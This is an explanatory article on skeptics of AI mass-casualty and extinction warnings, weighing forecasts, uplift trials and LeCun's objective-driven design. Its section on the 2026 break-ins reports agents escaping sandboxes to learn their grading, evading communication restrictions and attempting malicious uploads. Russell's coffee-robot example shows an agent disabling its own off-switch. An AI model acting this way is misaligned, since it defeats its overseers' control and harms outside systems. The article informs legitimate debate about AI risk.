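# Skeptics of AI mass-casualty warnings: their arguments and evidence

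## What the warnings say and what the skeptics deny

Since about 2023, some researchers and company executives have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause or enable the deaths of very large numbers of people in the coming decades. Most of the warnings concern large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text. LLMs now underlie chatbots and most AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Other researchers think the warnings are overblown, though they often disagree about why.

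People in this debate confuse two sizes of disaster. A mass-casualty catastrophe here means an event that kills millions of people without ending humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a mass-casualty catastrophe because it killed tens of millions of people, but humanity recovered.

Many of the skeptics' best-known remarks dismiss the idea that machines will take over or wipe everyone out. Someone could agree and still expect an AI-assisted epidemic to kill five million people, because a disease can kill that many without reaching every community on Earth. Forecasters give the two outcomes different odds. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* summarizes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records of prediction) put the chance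 of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8% and the chance of extinction from one at 0.01%. The tournament's experts gave 3% and 1%.

### Misuse and loss of control

The warnings describe two main routes to mass death. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. In loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators do not stop them in time.

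*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives one of the fullest statements of the worry about misuse. Amodei argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. He fears that AI will change this by guiding an average person through weeks or months of laboratory work and correcting mistakes along the way, as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. Given millions of people and a few years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more."

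Amodei nonetheless thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as one becomes widely feasible. He concedes some merit in the objection that people who want to kill may not want to use germs. Germs can infect the attacker and are hard to aim at particular victims, and preparing an attack takes more patience than most violent people have. Amodei replies that even if the motive is very rare, one person who has it could be enough.

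Warnings that AI misuse could kill millions are mostly about biological attacks. Cyberattacks are the other common example of misuse, and AI-led ones have already happened, some of them for state espionage. But Amodei thinks they are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and he is more hopeful that defenders can keep up with them.

Warnings about loss of control reached an unusually large audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems behave as people want), publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all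 humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Coxon fears AI systems that do not exist yet, and told CBS News that today's AI is safe to use (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026). The danger would come from AI that improves itself, can "hack anything" and can "acquire real power and resources," as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Recent events contributed to Coxon's decision to speak out. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past barriers that should have kept them offline and broke into some of the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon took this as a sign of worse to come. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts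 see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) also interviewed security specialists, who were alarmed but saw the kind of problem their field has fought for decades.

The posts are testimony more than argument, and neither explains how a break-in would lead to everyone's death. Even Axios, which urged readers to take the warnings seriously, called them impossible to validate. Critics suspect the companies of hyping their products. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, since resigning is unlikely to help market a company, but sincerity is weak evidence that a forecast is right. Insiders also disagree with one another. Amodei rejects the view that misaligned AI is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles," but calls it a real risk.

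One warning could be wrong even if the other is right. Coxon and Hubinger wrote about uncontrollable AI killing all humans, while Amodei's bioweapons scenario requires an AI that obeys a terrorist. Proof that AI will never escape human control would therefore answer the first warning but not the second.

### Three groups of skeptics

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who led AI research at Meta for years, denies that AI will escape human control. He argues that language models lack abilities a dangerous agent would need, and that engineers can design later systems to stay within limits.

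Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, see AI as a "normal technology" that will change society gradually, as electricity did. They dispute claims about bioweapons and other misuse, mainly by asking what AI adds to the means attackers already have.

AI ethics scholars such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms AI systems already cause, such as wrongful arrests. Their argument could be right even if a catastrophe were quite likely.

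Two terms are central to the dispute over misuse. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with AI than with other available resources, such as the internet. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose 30 of 100 beginners can pick a front-door lock after an evening of online videos, and 36 can after an evening with a chatbot. The uplift is the difference, six people in 100. The marginal risk is the extra burglary that results, which might be close to zero if most burglars would break a window instead. Researchers have tested for uplift in biology by giving novices laboratory tasks. The marginal risk of an epidemic is much harder to observe, so people have turned to forecasts.

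### A survey of the risk from biology

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it called the largest study of expert views on the subject. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched the best of five expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting problems from laboratory work with viruses.

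Most participants expected AI to pass that mark after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. The right figure now isn't necessarily 1.5%, because experts who imagined AI passing the test in the 2030s may have assumed it would also have other abilities by then and based their estimates on all of them together.

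If the yearly risk *p* stays constant and each year is independent, the chance of at least one such epidemic in 25 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^25. That is about 7% for a yearly risk of 0.3%, and about 31% for 1.5%. These figures are only illustrative, since the experts answered for a single year and both AI and the defenses against disease will change. The survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths is also well below millions, so an epidemic could meet it without being a mass-casualty catastrophe. "Human-caused" could include a laboratory accident as well as an attack.

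A separate model comes closer to the scale of Amodei's warning. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgment to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The estimate rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The report estimates that this higher risk would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, though a few enormous outbreaks could account for much of that average.

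The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey also thought precautions would help a great deal. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, and AI companies also made their models' safeguards harder to get around.

These 46 people may not represent their field. The institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect between 5 and 15 hours of work, according to *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critical post on a forum for the effective altruism movement. About 3% finished. People who already worry about engineered epidemics were presumably more willing to spend the time.

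### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection, which would hold even if every invited expert had replied. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a probability is not a reason. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. They consider three ways a forecaster might supply such evidence and reject each for existential risk from AI.

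The most familiar way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. Insurers price a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always involves judgment, but for car accidents the choice makes little difference. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps determine whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

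A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. They use thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls as size rises, then estimate how often impacts too large for anyone to have seen occur. They use physics and nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on loss of control.

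That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers." Their main evidence is the same 2022 tournament, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. Participants' written explanations contained much speculation and little quantitative modeling.

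Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record can't show whose judgment to trust, and offer a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. A second knows it too but never forecasts below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Their scores differ only on events whose true probability is under 1%, and even there only slightly. If ε is the 1% floor, the average gap under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, is of order ε², so it takes close to 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, to distinguish the gap from chance. With the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, which pushes unsure forecasters' estimates upward. Self-selection also raises estimates, since people who believe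 AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research.

This is a strong case against treating Hubinger's 10% as a measurement, but it applies less well to epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor briefly extend their objection to catastrophes short of extinction, but forecasters do have a small number of past biological attacks to work from. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, who counts fewer than a couple dozen attacks ever. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate very far from this record to estimate the risk of a mass-casualty attack.

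A reader commenting on the essay objected that if nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, nobody can call it small either. The reader also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with their doubts about estimating that risk. They had partly answered this in a footnote, arguing that the burden of evidence is unequal because people use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. That is a reasonable rule about who has to make the case to a government, but it gives no reason to think the danger is low. Forecasters in this field have also underestimated AI. The institute's experts expected AI's virology skills to develop years later than they did.

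Others reply that governments act on some estimate whether or not they state it. A government that declines to make DNA suppliers screen their orders has in effect judged that the rule is worth less than it costs. In the survey's influenza scenario, screening and AI safeguards together cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. Even at the minimum toll of 100,000 deaths, that would prevent an expected 850 deaths a year. Officials may think this figure is far too high, but they then have a lower estimate in mind and can defend it.

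Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across the whole range of risk estimates, including the possibility that the risk is negligible. DNA screening easily meets this standard because it would also hinder an attacker who learned from textbooks rather than AI. Current screening has gaps, as shown by an MIT study Amodei cites in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Halting AI development would be a huge mistake if the risk is one in a million, and carrying on as before would be one if Hubinger is right. Neither choice is safe across the whole range, so people will have to argue about how big the risk is, even though the estimates are poor.

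## LeCun's case that AI will not escape human control

LeCun left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build an alternative to LLMs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, are deeply worried about AI, but LeCun isn't worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He also has "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers.

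LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he has no doubt machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain. He believes that LLMs will not get there, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that engineers can build firm limits into the systems that do get there, and that progress will be slow enough for them to learn from mistakes. His doubts about LLMs are only a reason to expect a delay, so his long-run confidence depends on the other three claims.

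### What language models lack

In a 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said of reaching human-level AI by scaling up LLMs, "This is just not going to happen." His main reason is that LLMs lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how an action will change the world. A person can foresee that a glass will break if they nudge it off a table. A machine with a world model could likewise predict the results of possible actions and pick a good one. LeCun said in April 2026 that almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)).

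LeCun thinks text alone can't teach a machine how the world works. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he estimated that an LLM trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 10^15 bytes, or 50 times as much. Raw bytes are a crude measure, since one second of vision is much like the next, but children do learn things about objects and falling that few people write down.

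In the same lecture, LeCun gave a mathematical argument that LLMs are "doomed." An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1% and 500 tokens, the probability is about 0.7%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. It does not apply to a model that notices a bad step and goes back, or to the final answer of a system that writes a thousand answers and keeps one that passes a check.

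AI systems have since solved problems that, by this formula, should be far beyond their abilities. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*). *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. LeCun's 2024 slides had listed reasoning, planning and math among the things LLMs do badly.

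By the time LeCun spoke in Seoul on October 12, 2026, he was saying that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge humans have already built up, except in mathematics and software development, according to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. He makes this exception because, as he told Manyika, a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can grade its own attempts and improve, while most questions in life can't be checked this way.

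Even so, the exception weakens LeCun's case considerably, because software is the field where an AI system could most easily escape human control. Breaking into a computer resembles proving a theorem in that the attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked. An agent could therefore be very good at hacking even if it were very bad at loading a dishwasher.

LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, though his phrase at Brown, "completely helpless," is now too strong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. But the five best models got at least 96% right on a single try. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid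 robot?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes with a simulated humanoid. For now, an AI system this clumsy would probably need people's help to do much physical damage.

LeCun also has new evidence for his preferred approach. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that he and Randall Balestriero posted a study in October 2026 in which, they say, a small model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If they are right, LeCun has been backing the better design, but the result would be less reassuring about control, because world models that are cheap to build could bring very capable machines sooner.

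LeCun's case also rests partly on LLMs being weak. His 2024 slides call them "not controllable." A forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, points out that many safety researchers agree with him, and that he thinks LLMs are too weak to be a threat. That argument gets weaker as LLMs become more capable. In Seoul he said developers can fine-tune LLMs (adjust them with further training) so that they don't give dangerous answers. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the lecture that nobody could fix LLMs without a major redesign.

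### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made their best-known argument against an AI takeover in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that people link intelligence with dominance because humans descend from primates that used intelligence to climb social hierarchies. In their view, intelligence is a tool, like horns, and doesn't create the desire to dominate. Orangutans, for example, are clever but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one.

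The essay does not rule out other routes to mass death. LeCun and Zador say that people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, though under human command. On misuse, LeCun offers more a hope than a plan, writing in his 2024 slides that the good guys' "AI police" will take down evil AI.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied on Facebook that a machine can resist being switched off without having an instinct to do so. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to collect rewards, in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button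 that switches off the human.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the human has a 1% chance of intervening. The robot expects 0.99 points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button, so it presses the button. It would do so however small the human's chance of intervening. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and gain resources, since both help it achieve the goal.

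LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also argued that people can attack a machine physically, and can build a second machine specialized in stopping the first. His main argument was that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, when every carmaker fits brakes.

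The toy example partly supports LeCun. If the designer subtracts half a point for pressing the button, the robot leaves it alone, but the designer has to know about the button. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective. LeCun said designers could add terms as problems appeared, and noted that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks and time spent in its app. Russell thought this proved his own point, since a company full of capable engineers had given a very powerful system the wrong objective.

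Russell showed that a motive to disable people can arise without anyone programming it, but not that real systems will usually have one. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading attempts to prove something more general face five challenges. LeCun is right that intelligence brings no lust for power, but the people he is answering mostly don't rely on the claim that it does. Bengio, who moderated, thought the dispute came down to whether people can give machines the right objectives. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell would not.

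### Limits built into the machine

LeCun's own answer is a design he calls objective-driven AI, which he set out in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains its parts. Suppose a household robot has to bring someone coffee. A perception module estimates the state of the room from the robot's sensors. An actor module proposes a series of movements, and a world model predicts the state of the room after each one. A cost module scores those predictions, giving better outcomes lower scores. The actor revises the movements until it can't lower the predicted cost any further. The robot then carries out the first movement, and the cycle starts again.

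Safety comes from what goes into the cost. Call the predicted states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. In a simple version, the robot looks for the movements that minimize

C(*s*ₙ) + G(*s*₁) + G(*s*₂) + … + G(*s*ₙ).

C measures how far the final state is from the goal, and G is a guardrail whose value rises when a state is dangerous. Because G applies at every step, the robot should reject a plan that would scald a child along the way, even if it would deliver the coffee. An LLM learns good behavior in training but may not show it later, whereas LeCun's machine would test each plan against its guardrails before acting. This is why he thinks guardrails can make it "safe by construction."

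Larger tasks would use several layers of planning. For a trip from New York University to Paris, the top layer would set getting to the airport as the first step. A lower layer would plan the taxi ride, and a still lower one would plan the walk to the street. Every layer would have guardrails.

The hard part is writing G. A limit on how fast a robot's arm may move near a person is easy to specify and measure, but "don't harm anyone" is not. The 2022 paper suggests some built-in drives, including hunger when the battery is low, curiosity, and pleasure at the joy of nearby people. Steven Byrnes replies in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that several of these would work against control. A robot driven to avoid a low battery, for example, has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from the charger.

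Byrnes doubts that the kindly drives would work either. Engineers might have people label videos for signs of joy, pain and praise, train a network to predict the labels, and freeze it inside the cost module. The robot would then search for whatever scores highest. People strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the robot for more, might score highly. This is an extreme example of an ordinary problem. A planner searches a huge range of possibilities, including ones unlike anything in the labeled videos, and favors those the network mistakenly scores too high. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that AI has surprised people this way for decades, and that getting it to follow the spirit of a task as well as the letter is still a central problem.

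Even a perfect G would evaluate only predictions, which may be wrong. According to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), a robot can practice for millions of steps and still be unprepared when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected. To address this, LeCun and three colleagues developed a world model that responds to such surprises while it plans. In his 2024 lecture, LeCun listed preventing bad plans where the world model is uncertain as one of the problems still to solve.

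His positions on changing a machine's objectives are also in tension. In 2019 he said people must be able to update them, because nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set. But in the 2022 paper, neither learning nor outside modification can change the basic cost, to keep the machine from drifting toward bad behavior. Some flexibility comes from a second part of the cost module, the critic, which learns to predict future costs. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes the critic as the part that culture, norms and other people can influence. If designers get the basic cost wrong, though, retraining the critic may not fix the problem.

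Objective-driven AI may well be easier to control than an LLM. But the agents companies use today are mostly LLMs, which don't have the guardrails LeCun proposes.

### Learning from mistakes, as with jets

LeCun thinks engineers will work out how to control AI as they build it. Worrying now about how to control AI much smarter than people is, he says, like worrying in 1925 about the safety of jets that could carry hundreds of passengers across an ocean. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented. Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces the comparison. In Seoul, LeCun added that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear.

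This argument has merit, because engineers learn a great deal from working machines that they could not learn from speculation. LeCun also admits that there will be mistakes, and mentions that early jetliners lost their wings. But a jet crash kills at most a few hundred people and leaves wreckage for investigators to study. Learning by trial and error works if the errors are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice, and if the lessons still apply to the next, more powerful machine.

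Bengio doubted in 2019 that this would continue to hold. He wrote that as tools and organizations grow more powerful, they can more easily exploit gaps in their objectives, and each failure does more harm, which leaves less time to react. LeCun answered similar worries by saying that someone would have to design an existential threat on purpose. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since oil companies were not founded to warm the planet.

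In a 2024 lecture, LeCun said researchers would align AI through trial and error, testing it in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to isolate a program. Several such sandboxes failed in 2026.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded on a test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, also describe OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

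LeCun blames the companies for the incidents, which he called "totally preventable." He told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do," but that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed." He also said many AI labs don't understand the basics of cybersecurity.

LeCun is probably right about the sandboxes. His remark about the agents is odder, because it fits Russell's argument rather well. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into another company. They did it because it was a way to learn how to pass a test. That required only a goal and a designer who hadn't ruled out that way of reaching it, not a desire for power.

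Anthropic judged its own models more harshly. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models came across evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it, and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic called this behavior misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

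The configuration error supports LeCun's case, since a sealed sandbox would have contained the models. A more careful model would also have stopped at signs that the target was real. Such caution matters more once customers run agents on the open internet, where no sandbox contains them.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. They regard the incidents as mainly a security problem and reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. But they don't think decades-old security practice will be enough as agents become more capable. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they recommend research, usable tools and organizational changes to keep agents under control. They expect such controls to help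 more than further work on making the models themselves behave well.

Unlike LeCun, they say the incidents changed their minds. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

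The first admission is also a problem for LeCun, who once wrote, in a half-joking Facebook post quoted by Muehlhauser, that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design," and no regard for safety. He now says that leading labs build horrible sandboxes and don't understand security. The break-ins were nowhere near a takeover, but they show that companies can fail to build in safeguards. Calling a danger "totally preventable" justifies zero concern only if someone will actually prevent it.

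Kapoor and Narayanan think one of their main predictions held up: that dangerous behavior would appear before it could do great damage. The rogue agents became public knowledge while they were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces," and the public reacted fiercely. This also supports LeCun's analogy with jets, because the errors so far have been small enough to learn from. However, the record includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and many safety researchers expect agents to get better at hiding their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace, provided that companies and governments invest in it.

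## Narayanan and Kapoor on bioweapons and other misuse

An AI system that always obeys people could still help someone kill many others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to misuse AI, but they doubt that chatbots give would-be bioterrorists much that they couldn't find on the internet. They also think training models to refuse harmful requests is a weak defense.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), they and many colleagues proposed comparing each new model with existing models and ordinary technology, and taking account of defenses already in place. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they report that openly released models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in fake sexual images of real people. They have since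 admitted that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking.

Narayanan and Kapoor also checked the popular warning about election deepfakes against actual cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half of the cases involved no intent to deceive, and the two judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet. They say the hard parts come afterward, when an attacker has to get materials, do the laboratory work without spoiling it or falling ill, and spread the pathogen so that it harms people.

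The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed at the last of these in 1995, when it attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent. The attack was chemical rather than biological, but the difficulty was similar. According to Transformer, the cult had made enough to kill hundreds of people and possibly thousands, but released it so crudely that only 14 died. The example only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI agents are already good at some kinds of logistics and might help a future cult with the step that Aum botched.

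### Why refusals are a weak defense

Narayanan and Kapoor next claim that a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious website. The email may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the website, which the model has no access to, so to avoid writing phishing emails it would have to refuse to write any emails at all.

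They think much the same is true of biology, because most of an attacker's questions would be about biology in general. To be sure of never helping a bioterrorist, a model would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering, including those from people developing vaccines. They compare this to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things." They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them. They also accept that refusals can slow down casual wrongdoers.

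Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defenses should be at the later stages of an attack, when the attacker has to act in the world. Email filters, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it. For biology, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, recommends concentrating on the stages where an attacker buys materials and suppliers screen orders. Narayanan and Kapoor also see value in companies reviewing accounts after the fact, since hundreds of requests reveal more about a person's aims than one does.

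The argument about context is more convincing for a single email than for the scenario that worries Amodei, in which an AI guides an amateur through weeks or months of laboratory work. Someone who needs that much help will reveal a lot, and would be much easier to spot than a skilled attacker who asks a few narrow questions.

The claim that the information is already available also needs qualifying. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer to a typed question and trying, probably without success, to find the pieces. Researchers can measure how much that difference matters.

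### The first experiments

In 2023, researchers had three small groups of students without scientific training use chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that LLMs would make the means of causing a pandemic widely accessible. But they hadn't tested how students would do with only the internet, so they couldn't measure how much the chatbots added.

The research organization RAND added that comparison in a 2024 study. It randomly assigned groups drawn from 45 participants, with varied knowledge of biology and LLMs, to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. The plans of the groups with LLMs did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar test with 50 people who had biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant advantage from using an LLM. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this an improvement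 on earlier work, but objected that looking things up for a few hours is a small part of making a weapon. They wanted to know whether AI could help someone get a laboratory, equipment and supplies.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), which Kapoor co-authored, reviewed these studies. It concluded that the LLMs of the time did not pose an immediate risk, and that nobody had tested whether better access to information made the later stages of an attack more likely to succeed. It also described the research as immature. A study of 45 people can easily miss a real effect, and the models in these experiments are now very old.

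### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view came from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus. The staff taught safety but not technique, and participants had to work out which supplies they needed. The AI companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous questions, were turned off.

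Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

The other results are somewhat better for the LLMs. Their users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On one, which involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of LLM users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those with the internet alone. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

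After seeing how few people had finished, they chose a statistical model to pool the results. It estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The estimated probability that LLMs helped at all was about 85%.

The estimate is imprecise because the work was harder than expected. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of completing each, and that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks. The chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or about 6%. If an LLM raised each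 chance to 44%, the chance of completing all three would rise to about 8.5%, a difference of fewer than two people in groups of this size.

So the trial is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. If an amateur's chance of success is one in a million, multiplying it by 1.4 hardly affects public safety. The same multiplier matters more if thousands of people are likely to try, or if the attacker starts with a realistic chance.

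The trial also left out some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies to choose from, and didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have a harder time, with or without AI.

### How much of the failure was bad advice?

Many people took the result as proof that text can't replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the LLMs.

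They concentrated on a task whose first step, choosing the right materials from a list and a suitable way to combine them, could be done at a computer. In the LLM group, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people completed the task. It looked as though nearly everyone had planned well and most had then failed at the lab work.

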